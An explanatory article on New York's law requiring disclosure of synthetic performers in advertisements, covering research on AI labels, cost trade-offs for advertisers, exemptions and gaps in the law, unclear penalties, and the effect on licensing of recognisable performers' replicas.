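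Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons in two experiments. An "AI-generated" label lowered people's trust in a headline and their willingness to share it, even when the headline was true or written by a human. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

Even a small drop in viewers' response to a labeled ad could matter to a large advertiser. Suppose a live actor costs $3,000 more than a synthetic performer, and losing 1% of viewers' response wastes 1% of the campaign's budget. The live actor is then the better choice if the label reduces response by more than 0.15% on a $2 million campaign, or by more than 15% on a local furniture shop's $20,000 campaign. The law is therefore more likely to save work in national advertising than in the small jobs that clients seem to have moved to AI first.

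The disclosure duty has several gaps. It binds only advertisers who know about the synthetic performer, so a company that buys finished footage has a reason not to ask how the agency made it. The text passed by the New York State Senate also exempts the newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services that carry the advertisement. It exempts AI translation of a human performer, and promotion for films, programmes and games that use the synthetic performer in the same way, so a studio could show a film's synthetic actor in the trailer without a label.

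The penalty for breaking the law is still unclear. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*, a law firm's client alert, notes that the statute does not define a violation, name an enforcer or give individuals an express right to sue. The firm expects the state's attorney general to enforce it. An advertiser that ran 300 unlabelled versions of a commercial would owe $1,000 if the campaign counted as one violation and $1,496,000 if each version counted separately. In August, Neumann (2026), in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*, still described several provisions as open to interpretation. No penalty seems to have become public by early December 2026.

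An advertiser can avoid the label by using a replica of a recognisable person, which New York does not count as a synthetic performer. The advertiser then needs that person's consent and must pay whatever fee they can negotiate. An advertisement that uses an unknown actor's replica may still need the label if nobody recognises the face. The extra licensing work that the disclosure law creates is therefore likely to go to performers who are already well known.
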